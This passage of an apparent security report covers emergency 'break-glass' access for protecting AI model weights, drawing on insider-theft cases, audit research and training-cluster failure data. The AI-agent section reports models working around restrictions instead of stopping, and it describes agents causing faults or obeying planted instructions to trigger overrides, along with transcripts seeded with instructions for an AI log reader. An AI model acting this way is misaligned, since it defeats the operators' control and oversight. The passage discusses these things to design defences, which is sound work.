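These failures and guidelines point to one engineering rule, which is that an emergency path must not depend on the thing it is meant to repair. Let *D(e)* be everything that emergency path *e* needs in order to work, whether directly or through something else. The path can be used to repair component *r* only if:

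*r ∉ D(e)*

People miss the indirect dependencies. Cloudflare's override needed a storage service, which depended on another company's cloud. *D(e)* also includes things that don't look like part of the access system, such as the page with the phone numbers and the door to the building.

No single path is likely to satisfy the rule for every component, so AWS asks for a process for each failure. Companies should also test with the rule in mind, because signing in to an emergency account every 90 days while everything else is healthy shows that the credentials work, but not that they would work without the network. Facebook had long run "storm" drills that took whole data centres offline, and these helped it restart safely in 2021, but it had never simulated losing the backbone.

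Making an emergency access path independent of other systems can weaken security, because many of those systems, such as the approval service and the log server, are controls. The AWS route that bypasses the external directory would presumably still work for a dismissed employee who had been removed from that directory, so someone would have to remember to revoke that person's emergency access separately.

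A company should therefore remove only the dependencies that would block a particular repair. On a training cluster, an engineer who has to restart the identity service needs a way in that works without it, but that access doesn't need to include the weight storage. Once the service is running, any request for the weights can go through two-party control as usual. However, someone with full control of an identity server can usually change its records of people's roles, and could use the repair to become both Weight Reader and Export Approver.

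## How does an emergency path become an insider's route?

Linwei Ding stole AI secrets from Google without needing emergency access. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* explains that his ordinary work as a software engineer gave him access to confidential information. He uploaded more than two thousand pages of it to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he was also discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another.

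The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors list no model weights among the stolen material and mention no override. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret verdict stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network,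 according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Better break-glass rules would have done nothing to stop this theft. A company worried about insiders should first look at what people can reach on an ordinary day. But once it has removed weight access from everyday roles, the emergency path may be the easiest way left to reach the weights. An insider could exploit it in roughly five ways:

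1. Staff use the override so often that one more use attracts no attention.
2. An emergency credential works at all times, so whoever holds or steals it doesn't need an emergency.
3. The person who wants access declares the emergency, or causes it.
4. Access, keys or copies remain after the session ends.
5. The second person approves out of habit, or is in on the theft.

### An exception that people use every day

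In the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) let an emergency procedure become routine. In an "exigent letter", the FBI asked a phone company to hand over call records at once because of an emergency and said that a subpoena was on the way. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that one headquarters unit had issued at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006. That is about 16 a month. Many involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested the subpoena.

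Employees of three phone companies worked in the unit's office, an arrangement one senior official compared to "having the ATM in your living room". Requests became steadily more casual. Agents asked by email or on post-it notes, or looked at the records on a phone company employee's screen. Sometimes the phone companies' employees wrote the exigent letters themselves and gave them to the FBI to sign.

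Fine's office interviewed 29 employees of the unit, and 27 of them had little or no earlier experience with national security letters, the lawful procedure that the exigent letters replaced. Those 27 had probably learned only the emergency procedure. Nobody there seems to have been stealing anything, but an agent who wanted to look up a number for private reasons could easily have passed the request off as routine.

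Australia's national system of online patient records, My Health Record, has a milder version of the problem. Patients can restrict who sees their record, and clinicians can override the restriction in an emergency. Overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, according to a Government News report on the Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019). Some of the increase may reflect growth, because in February 2019 the system began to include everyone who hadn't opted out.

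*Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) reports that only 8.2% of the overrides were on records that had a restriction. The rest look more like habit or confusion than snooping, but they would make deliberate misuse harder to spot, as the thousands of routine overrides did in Norwegian hospitals.

The remedy, as in the hospitals, is a better ordinary route. The FBI eventually abolished exigent letters, trained its staff in the lawful procedure and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. Barrett and colleagues suggest a less drastic approach, in which engineering teams make a habit of reviewing the past week's break-glass events at the team meeting to find tasks that need a normal tool.

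### A credential that works on a quiet day

An emergency account for lockouts has to work at all times, so a thief who gains access to it can use it without convincing anyone that something has broken.

The closest documented case is that of Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York technology company who had access to its cloud server credentials. Prosecutors don't describe these as emergency credentials, but Sharp could use them at any time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, he used his administrator access in December 2020 to download gigabytes of confidential data. He also altered the company's log retention rules and changed file names to make it look as though co-workers were responsible.

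Sharp's case suggests that a safe and a sign-in alert aren't enough if the emergency account can change its own records. The logs and alerts should go to a system that the emergency account can't control. If that system breaks down too, a different account can repair it.

Keeping weight access out of the emergency account also protects the weights if someone steals the credential.

### Taking the requester's word for it

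Suppose an access system grants an override to anyone on the emergency list who ticks a box marked "emergency". The box stops only honest people who have no emergency, because a thief on the list can tick it at any time.

The exigent letters relied on a rule of this kind. An FBI employee stated that there was an emergency, and the phone company accepted the statement. Fine found that the letters, unlike proper requests, needed no approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. Most of the people who signed them presumably believed they were doing their jobs. Self-declaration can therefore fail even when nobody means to steal anything, because people under pressure stretch "emergency" to cover whatever they need to finish that day.

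Asking people for their reasons afterwards has the same weakness. *Handling of personal information* describes a survey by the Australian privacy regulator, OAIC, of health-care providers that had used the My Health Record override. Only 14 respondents (5%) gave no reason that the law allows. This is mildly reassuring about how well providers know the rules, but the reasons were self-reported, and a provider who had looked at a record improperly could also have named a lawful reason.

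A better rule would be to check the declaration against something the requester didn't write. At Google, people who open sensitive data can attach a structured reference, such as a customer's case number, and software can then check whether the data belongs to that customer, according to Barrett and colleagues. On a training cluster, the reference could be an incident ticket. The system should check that the ticket concerns the requested component and that somebody else, or an automatic monitor, created it before the request. Otherwise the engineer can open a ticket and then cite it.

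### Causing the emergency

Between about 2014 and May 2016, David Tinley, a contract employee of Siemens in Pennsylvania, planted code in programs he had designed for the company so that they would malfunction after a certain date. The faults were real, but Siemens didn't know their cause and needed Tinley to fix them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019). The court sentenced him to six months in prison.

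SecurityWeek reports that the programs were spreadsheets for managing orders and that Siemens paid Tinley for the repairs. He appears to have gained work rather than access to secrets. But the same method would get past most checks that an emergency is real. If Siemens had checked whether the spreadsheets were really failing, it would have found that they were, and Tinley was the natural person to call because he had written them.

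Sharp also joined the team repairing the damage from his own theft. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million. The U.S. Department of Justice doesn't claim that the repair work gave him any new access. But if a company widens its responders' permissions during an intrusion, an intruder on the response team would get those permissions too.

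Infrastructure engineers are especially well placed to do this. Their job is to restart services, change settings and take machines out of use, and almost every permission that lets someone repair a storage system also lets them break it. They also make honest mistakes that look like sabotage. On the night the training run stalled, a bad setting in the storage system could have been a mistake or sabotage.

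An insider could instead wait for a real fault, but that might take a long time. If a cluster has ten serious storage faults a year and the engineer shares on-call duty equally with 13 others, a fault falls on the engineer's shift about 0.7 times a year, so the average wait is around 17 months. An engineer who causes the fault can choose a night when the approver is tired or new.

What would count as independent evidence? Let *C(u)* be everything that the requester *u* can alter without anyone's help, *s* the signal that reports the fault, and *f* the fault itself. The signal is worth something only if the requester can't fake it:

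*s ∉ C(u)*

A reading from a monitoring system that another team runs would pass, while a status page that the requester can edit would not. But this shows only that the fault exists. To rule out a manufactured emergency, the company would also need to know that the requester couldn't have caused it:

*f ∉ C(u)*

Infrastructure engineers could rarely meet the second condition, because people who can fix a component can usually break it too. They do meet it for some faults, such as a power failure at the building or an outage at an outside supplier. For other faults, the company can check who last changed the failing component. If it was the requester, a different engineer should do any part of the repair that touches the weights.

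This rule would mostly affect innocent people, because engineers often break things they have just been working on, so it should apply automatically and without implying guilt. It would also take some time, and a small team may not have a second engineer who understands the system.

Tinley's scheme shows why the second engineer is worth having. Siemens had been calling him in for about two years when, in May 2016, he was out of town and couldn't fix the latest fault in person. He gave Siemens staff the password for the spreadsheets, and they discovered the planted code, according to SecurityWeek. Requiring a separate person to diagnose the fault would make this kind of check routine, so that it wouldn't depend on the usual engineer being away.

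These measures don't stop a patient insider who waits for a real fault, or one who causes a fault through a component that somebody else changed last. They do make misuse harder, because the insider has to cause an actual outage instead of just ticking a box. An outage costs the company money and brings in other engineers who want to know why it happened. The company can also refuse to treat a real storage fault as a reason to read the weights, since many repairs don't require reading them.

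### What stays behind after the session

An override can cause harm after the emergency has ended. In My Health Record, emergency access to a patient's record lasts for up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency. That may suit a patient who is in hospital all week. But if the emergency ends within an hour, whoever used the override has non-emergency access that nobody approved for the rest of that period.

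Ending the session on time removes only the access that came with it. While the session is open, the engineer may see passwords, create a new account or give an existing one extra permissions, all of which can keep working after it closes. A company should change any secret the engineer could have seen, and cancel any account or permission created during the session unless someone else approves it. This work is tedious and easy to put off once the cluster is running again. The consultant at ReliabilityFirst gave similar advice about repair crews on the power grid.

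Data copied through an emergency path can remain long after the emergency ends. In one investigation of a leak to the press, the FBI used an exigent letter to obtain reporters' phone records and put them in a database. They stayed there for over three years, until Fine's investigators found that the FBI had obtained them improperly. Many requests also lacked a date range, so the FBI collected and kept more records than it needed. After reviewing its files, it purged the records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers listed in the exigent letters and in the paperwork it had later drawn up to cover them.

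The FBI could purge those records because they were in its own databases. A company can likewise delete temporary copies of the weights that an engineer made inside the protected environment, if it keeps a list of them, but it can't delete a copy that has left. It has to guard against that during the session, by keeping the repair inside the environment and limiting what can leave it.

### Approvers who don't really decide

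FBI staff had several explanations for issuing letters they knew to be inaccurate. Some thought someone else had reviewed or approved the letters. Others had inherited the practice and felt they couldn't change it, and some pointed out that the phone companies accepted the letters. Fine reports that FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and didn't stop it. About three years after the practice began, they had the wording revised and approved continued use of the letters.

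In 2006 the FBI tried to fix the paperwork by issuing 11 "blanket" letters for records it already had, in some cases for more than three years. None of the letters disclosed that the FBI already had the records. An approval given after access can't have influenced the decision to grant it. Two-party control avoids this problem by requiring approval first.

Real approval from a second person reduces the risk a great deal. Suppose 20 people can request or approve access to the weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them. (Czapiński and Wolafka used the same figure for the chance of causing an outage.) The chance that at least one of the 20 is willing is:

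*1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%*

The chance that at least two are willing, so that one can request and the other approve, is:

*1 − 0.999²⁰ − 20 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.02%*

That is about a hundred times smaller, and the two would still have to find each other. But the calculation assumes that an honest approver always refuses a thief. If approvers grant half of all bad requests, the risk rises back to about 1%. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful for close friends or for colleagues whom the same outsider is bribing or threatening.

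The practical controls therefore mostly make it easier to refuse. Barrett and colleagues recommend letting approvers who felt pressured to agree escalate the request to a security team afterward, and having someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them. For model weights, it would also help to choose an approver who is outside the team whose run has stalled and won't be blamed for the delay.

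An insider may not need a willing accomplice. If all the approvers use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, someone who breaks into one can probably break into others and approve a request in a colleague's name. For very risky operations, Google also requires confirmation on a separate, hardened phone. Barrett and colleagues say the phone confirms that the person at the keyboard really made the request, so it protects against a stolen login but not against a dishonest account owner. Having the approver confirm on a phone too would make them harder to impersonate.

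### AI agents that do operations work

Some of the engineering work on a cluster may now be done by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent can restart a failed service overnight without waking anyone. It can also invoke emergency access if it runs under an identity permitted to do so. A break-glass system that requires confirmation and a reason won't keep it out, because a language model can supply both.

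An override is an easily available way around a refusal. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The report isn't about break-glass access, but its findings are a good reason not to leave emergency credentials where an agent can use them.

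He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, propose keeping all such credentials away from agents. An agent in their design can't change live systems directly. It proposes an action, such as opening one port in a firewall, and a separate service checks the proposal and issues a signed certificate for it. The broker, a program that stands between the agent and the cloud, then does the following:

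1. It checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is still valid, and that nobody has used it before.
2. It checks that the system hasn't changed too much since the certificate was issued.
3. It obtains a temporary credential limited to that action and carries the action out.
4. It signs a record of the result.

Emergency access does not go through this process. A human operator signs an override request, and the broker verifies the signature and checks the request against a separate emergency policy. Every override triggers an alert. The agents' programs never hold the emergency credentials.

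He and Yu built a prototype and sent it nine kinds of bad request, such as reused certificates and actions that didn't match their certificates, with 1,000 cases of each. The prototype rejected all of them, and it added only about 28 milliseconds to a typical change on Kubernetes. But none of the nine attacks tried to reach the emergency credentials. He and Yu assume in their security proof that agents can't reach those credentials, and the company has to ensure that they can't.

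The design also has gaps for a company that wants to protect weights. It controls changes to live systems but lets agents keep read-only access for gathering evidence. Copying weights mainly requires read access, so the company would have to put weight files under the broker's control as well. The override, as described, needs only one operator's signature, so a human insider who can sign could still use it alone. The override also passes through the broker, so it can't be used to repair the broker, which breaks the rule that an emergency path shouldn't depend on the thing it repairs.

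Letting only people hold the credential may not be enough if an agent works on the same computer, because an agent running in an engineer's session can often use whatever the engineer has already unlocked. It would help to require the engineer to touch a physical security key for each override, preferably on a machine where no agent runs.

An agent could also set off an emergency without using the credential. If it has permission to restart storage, it can cause a fault, either by mistake or by following instructions an attacker planted in something it read, and then report that only an override will fix it. The engineer who gets that report should check the monitoring data directly, rather than rely on the agent's summary, before using the credential.

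## Can review after the event catch misuse?

The morning after the storage repair, a reviewer who wasn't there has to decide whether the engineer's override was justified. The cluster is running again, and the engineer's account of the night is probably true. If it's false, the reviewer has to find that out from whatever the systems recorded.

### What the record has to contain

A log is of little use if the person under review can edit it. The US certification rule for health-record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, requires that the software be unable to change, overwrite or delete its audit entries, and that it be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log. If users can switch auditing off, only a limited set of them may do so. On a cluster, an administrator can often bypass the software and edit the log files directly. As Sharp's theft suggested,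 each entry should go immediately to a system that the administrator can't control.

The record also has to show what the person did after logging in. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an entry showing that someone installed a configuration file with a particular hash, a short string that identifies the exact version. Entries like that let a reviewer say with some confidence what the person did and didn't do.

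Interactive sessions are much harder to review. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can trivially bypass many of the tools that record them, such as a saved command history. A full transcript is better but can be very hard to read. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session, and a single connection can carry several sessions whose records are mixed together. Google uses software to look for malicious behaviour in the commands from such sessions, but concedes that this detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". For instance, an engineer could run a script named after the storage repair, and the transcript might show only the script's name.

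The reason for the override should refer to an incident ticket, which software can check. Barrett and colleagues say that such structured references have been key to auditing on Google's scale. The system in *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) relies even less on the user, because it looks for a plausible reason for each access to a patient's record. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) reports that it could explain more than 94% of accesses. A cluster operator could similarly check each override against the on-call rota and the alarm history, and send reviewers any that don't match. This would find careless misuse, but it would miss an insider who waits for a real fault on their own shift, because their override would match both records.

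### Teammates and a central security team

A reviewer needs to know what each command does and why someone might need it, so the best-placed reviewer is usually a teammate or manager, but a teammate may be a friend of the person under review. Hiring an outsider doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest, because an external auditor may want the company to hire them again, as Barrett and colleagues point out.

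At Google, teams review their own break-glass events, while a central security team looks for outside attackers. Colleagues can spot even well-disguised actions, such as someone repeatedly opening an unusual resource that they probably don't need. An outside attacker may break into one team and use its access to reach the next, and each team might see only a couple of odd actions and think nothing of them. The central team can also set tripwires that few other people know about.

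For model weights, it would make sense for both kinds of reviewer to examine the same override. A storage engineer could say whether the repair needed each command, and someone outside the team could then make the decision. Neither should be the person who approved the override. Adkins, Valchev and colleagues, in *Building a Culture of Security and Reliability*, another chapter of Google's book, add that reviewers should be free to decline if they lack the context to judge, and that seniority should not exempt anyone from review. Their advice is mainly about approvals given in advance, but it suits later review just as well.

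Google also treats an override as a sign that a safe tool is missing. It periodically audits how people use temporary access to its services, aiming to make that access unnecessary. For its foundational services, access requests are now so rare that a security team checks every one.

Checking for misuse and learning which tools engineers lack can conflict when one review does both. A friendly discussion about missing tools encourages honest engineers to talk openly, but a thief could also take part and might even be given a new tool as a result. The reviewer has to establish that the access was legitimate before asking how to make it easier.

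### The hospital that sent emails

The best evidence that following up improper access changes behaviour comes from a trial at a large American academic medical centre from January to July 2018 (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*). The hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, that same night and did not contact the other 225. The email told employees that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation.

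| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so this very large effect came from a simple email alone.

The trial covered only one hospital, though, and could count only the repeat violations that the monitoring system noticed. An employee who reacted to the email by borrowing a colleague's login would have counted as a success. Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" but also say that the hospital selected employees randomly, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Their description of the statistics mentions a test comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from another paper. One of the researchers, Culbertson, worked for Protenus. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don't Access That Medical Record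 If You Don't Have To* (2018) credits Protenus's product with helping to identify potential breaches. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2% and 40%, but the effect could well be smaller elsewhere.

The kind of violation matters more for model weights. Of the 326 repeat violations in the group without emails, 313 involved the same patient as the first, mostly because employees went back for another look at someone they were curious about. A warning can discourage that, but a thief who has copied the weights has no need to come back. The emails also came too late to prevent the first violation, which all 444 employees had already committed.

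The trial also suggests how quickly reviews should happen. In the group without emails, 27% of the repeat violations came within ten days of the first. A monthly review would have been too late to prevent many of them. Google gives no deadline for its manual audits. For an override that involved weights, a review the next working day seems reasonable, while people still remember what happened and any temporary copies are easy to trace.

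### Software that looks for improper access

Large organisations can't read every entry in their logs, so they use software to choose which ones a person should review. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) uses real data on 34.1 million accesses at two Boston hospitals over six months. Security staff had judged 1,504 of them, and about one in eight of those was a violation. Each judgement could take several phone calls and emails and an interview with the employee's supervisor, so the staff could manage only a few hundred cases in a review period.

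The software combined facts about each access, such as whether the employee and patient shared a surname, with patterns it had learned about groups of similar employees and patients. Given one violation and one proper access, its best versions ranked the violation as more suspicious about 99% of the time.

That near-perfect result came from a test that was easier than real work. Security staff tended to judge the conspicuous cases. They also picked suspicious employees first and then sampled what those employees had done, so everyone in the data was either entirely guilty or entirely innocent. Even a small error rate would produce too many false alarms in a log of this size. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of proper accesses, roughly in line with its reported accuracy, it would raise about 1.7 million false alarms over the six months and 34.1 million accesses.

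Most other studies use simulated logs. Yeng and colleagues tested several algorithms on simulated hospital data. The highest precision (the share of flagged cases that were malicious) was 0.655. A different algorithm had the highest recall (the share of malicious cases caught), at 0.977. When trained to separate malicious from ordinary behaviour, three algorithms reached a precision of 0.998, but few organisations have enough real thefts to train software that way. In *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.93 on a measure that combines precision and recall, also using simulated logs. They note that tests on real logs are rare.

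Google's detector is more relevant to an AI company. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018. It learns which documents, data tables and internal services each employee is likely to need, based on their team and the people they work with, and gives high scores to accesses that don't fit. The researchers tested it by asking 15 Google employees to look for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four search themes was AI research, including model weights.

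If analysts investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would find three or four of the 15 attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues reasonably consider this impressive in a company with more than 100,000 employees, and finding one attacker may expose others. But analysts would miss the other 11 or 12, even on the generous assumption that they recognise every attacker they investigate.

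Facade's main weakness is that it can't detect misuse that looks like the person's everyday work, and Google relies on other defences for that. An engineer who repairs storage systems may look normal while reading from them. Facade also discards suspicious events when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, because they usually share a good reason. That is sensible on an ordinary day, but during an outage half the team may be opening unusual files, and an insider misusing access could be hard to pick out among them.

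### Language models as log readers

The newest systems use language models to read the logs. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, use one model to turn each short stretch of a user's activity into a list of warning signs, and another to judge the sequence of lists. They did this because an earlier language-model system caught every attack in their benchmarks but raised many false alarms. On simulated insider attacks, their design scored 11 percentage points higher than the earlier system on a combined measure of precision and recall.

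However, nearly half of the stretches in that test were malicious, and Alghamdi and colleagues say their precision doesn't reflect how rare attacks are in the full logs. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises other recent benchmarks for reducing an analyst's work to multiple-choice questions. Its own benchmark has models search 51 days of raw records, although those records are synthetic too.

A language model can also explain why it flagged someone, which would be very useful to a reviewer if the explanation were reliable. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined detectors that learn to predict the ordinary working days of a simulated company's staff and flag days they predict badly. The detector's score partly reflected who the worker was, because it included fields such as their place in the organisation and their personality.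 When the score used only the fields about behaviour, the chance that it ranked an insider's bad day as more suspicious than one of the same person's normal days rose from 68% to 85%.

The explanations did worse. They pointed to patterns inside the model that were more active on days of misuse. When Angdembay removed these patterns, the model's predictions got worse, but no more so on days of misuse than on normal days. So the model used the patterns, but they had no special connection to misuse. Angdembay stresses that an alert is not evidence of misconduct.

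A company could still use a language model to summarise a long transcript or find the commands that accessed weight files, provided the reviewer can check the original. The reviewer needs the original because an insider writes part of the transcript, including file names and comments, and could plant instructions for the model there.

### A thousand overrides or twenty

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company has 1,000 overrides a year, of which 2 are malicious. Its review catches 80% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, a year looks like this:

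| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Honest | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.5 | 948.5 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged override is malicious is therefore:

*1.6 / 51.5 ≈ 3%*

The reviewer has to question about 31 honest engineers for every thief. After a few months, most people would expect the next flag to be a false alarm. The company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.16% for even half the flags to be correct.

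Hoang unintentionally shows how much the accuracy of flags depends on how common misuse is. In a simulation of 500 sessions, simple rules caught all 99 improper ones, and about 85% of the sessions they flagged were improper. That implies roughly 17 false alarms among the 401 ordinary sessions, or about 4%. If only 2 sessions in 1,000 were improper, the same rules would produce so many false alarms that only about 4% of flagged sessions would be improper.

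If better tools and ordinary permissions reduced the overrides to 20 a year, reviewers could read all of them in full, without using software to filter them. At two hours each, this would take one working week a year. If both malicious overrides were still among them, one in ten would be a theft, and reviewers would have good reason to stay alert.

Reading all 1,000 stories in full would take about 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. An AI company could afford that for something as valuable as its weights. For comparison, the privacy office at Johns Hopkins Medicine investigated about 20 to 40 cases a month. The difficulty is to keep reading carefully when 998 of the 1,000 stories are true. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps and that break-glass use can become routine, and each problem probably makes the other worse.

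### Does review make an override safe?

When the threat is a single curious employee, there is a decent argument for letting engineers override almost anything, provided the company has good logs and careful reviewers. The argument is that honest engineers get in quickly, and dishonest ones know that somebody will catch them. Hospitals justify their wide access in more or less this way.

It depends on the person having something to lose. Let *p* be the chance that review identifies the person, *L* what they would lose if it did, and *G* what they gain from the misuse. On a simple view, review deters them if:

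*p × L > G*

A nurse who looks up a neighbour's records gains very little and could lose a career, so even a modest *p* may be enough to deter this. Hospitals may have to rely on a modest *p*, because they typically audit only some of their alerts at the end of each cycle, according to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), which analyses auditing as a game between the hospital and its staff. The email trial is also consistent with deterrence, since employees learned from the message that *p* was higher than they had thought.

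For somebody stealing model weights, *G* may be very large and *L* may be small. An engineer who has already arranged to join a company abroad loses little by being fired, and may be out of reach of the courts before the review is finished. Raising *p* from 80% to 100% would do little to deter such a person, and would not deter an outsider using a stolen login at all, because the review would lead to the login's owner.

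The argument also assumes that the company can repair the harm once it discovers misuse. Menon and colleagues criticize hospital audits for happening only after the damage may have been done. In the illustrative company, review discovers 1.6 of the 2 malicious overrides each year. If both were thefts of weights, there would still be 2 stolen copies, because a copy can be complete before anyone opens the log.

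Review works on people who are tempted, careless or mistaken, as many who might misuse an override would be. Only a minority would be determined thieves ready to flee the country. Review catches the engineer who left a temporary account open or changed the wrong setting, which must happen far more often than theft. It can also stop an insider who copies one model and means to stay and copy the next. If each review leads to a better tool, there will be fewer overrides the next year, and the remaining ones will be easier to review properly.

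This is a strong case for reviewing every override, but it doesn't show that review can replace a second person's approval when the override would let someone copy the weights.

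## When does a training-cluster incident require access to weights?

Requiring a second person's approval for access to weights is a heavy burden only if engineers need that access often, such as after every crash. Large training runs crash several times a day, but engineers can fix most of the crashes without seeing any weights.

Developers publish a fair amount about what breaks during training but very little about who gets which permissions to fix it, so how much access each repair needs is mostly an inference from how the repair works. Some of the most detailed reports also come from developers that planned to publish their weights, and companies that keep theirs secret may work differently.

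### Where a run keeps its weights

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. Each GPU usually holds only a slice of the model. A job scheduler chooses the machines, starts the training program on them and restarts it after a failure. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers it needs to resume.

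Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights. The main training run saved a full checkpoint of 7.7 terabytes (TB) every 250 steps. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone take up about 1 TB, so a thief could steal them without copying most of the checkpoint.

In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup traced a checkpoint's path through a 504-GPU cluster. The training program copies the data from GPU memory to a buffer in main memory, and the operating system then sends it to shared storage. Over 55 days, Lablup counted 523 checkpoints, and storage use grew by about 510 TB, mainly because old checkpoints piled up.

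Other developers keep copies in more places. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores backups in the memory and on the local disks of other machines. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, a scheduled job copies finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. In all these cases, software moves the weights without anyone having to look at them.

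### How often large runs fail

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, is the usual reference point. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts, except the last, which is Meta's estimate.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between failures |
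|---|---|---|
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 56 hours |
| Beam, main training run | 6,144 | 5 hours |
| Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 3 hours |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours, if each server holds eight GPUs |
| Meta, larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes |

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 50 minutes if its servers failed at the rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs. The 18-minute estimate therefore seems to be based on either a higher failure rate per server at that scale or a different way of counting failures.

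Most training-cluster incidents have ordinary causes. Hardware accounted for 78% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000 GPUs, and faulty GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23%. At ByteDance, 17% of incidents over three months happened because engineers deliberately stopped the job to change its code or data.

Software handles many failures without human help. In Beam's largest reinforcement-learning run, automatic recovery resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. In ByteDance's 19 largest jobs, about 64% of failures went away after the system removed a machine, tried again or went back to an earlier version of the code.

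### Four levels of access

Incident tasks fall into four levels according to the access they require. Activations, which appear at level 3, are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs.

| Level | Access to weights | During an outage | During an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Remove a machine, restart the job | Isolate a machine, revoke a login |
| 2 | Handling weights without reading them | Restore or move an encrypted checkpoint | Check whether a checkpoint has changed |
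| 3 | Reading weights or activations | Trace numerical corruption | Examine a copy of a machine's memory |
| 4 | Taking weights out of the protected environment | Continue the run on another company's cluster | Send a disk image to outside investigators |

### Repairs that need no weights

Level 1 is by far the most common. If a GPU breaks, somebody, or more likely software, takes the machine out of use and tells the scheduler to restart the job. The training program then reads the last checkpoint without the engineer having to read it.

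Engineers can often diagnose even hard-to-locate failures without access to the weights. When a run hangs without an error message, Meta's diagnostic tool uses timing data to work out which machine the others are waiting for. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 1,500 failures they had caused deliberately, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. ByteDance's system compares stack traces, which list the functions each program is running.

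Other failures have administrative causes. Beam's job crashed when its credentials expired mid-run. On Lablup's cluster, automatic retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement.

A restart is safe at level 1 only if the engineer can't add unreviewed code, which could copy the weights. Reflection used one prepared software image for jobs, debugging sessions and relaunches, though its engineers still added some fixes during the run. A company could let operators restart the approved version freely but require a review of any new code, whatever the hour.

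### Moving weights without reading them

The typical level 2 task is a rollback to an earlier checkpoint. During K2-Horizon's training, a monitor checked the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, every 30 minutes and restarted the run if the loss had stayed too high. The largest model needed 40 rollbacks that went further back than the latest checkpoint. Once, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times and recovered only after a rollback to a point 500 steps earlier. Whoever chose that point needed the loss curve and a step number, but not the checkpoint's contents.

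Storage faults also belong here, including the one that stalled the engineer's training run. Beam's shared storage became slow or unreachable several times, and outside partners fixed it. Five companies, including the storage supplier, jointly operated Lablup's cluster. When loading data took more than eight hours, they found the cause by comparing measurements from every layer of the system and cut the time to under eight minutes.

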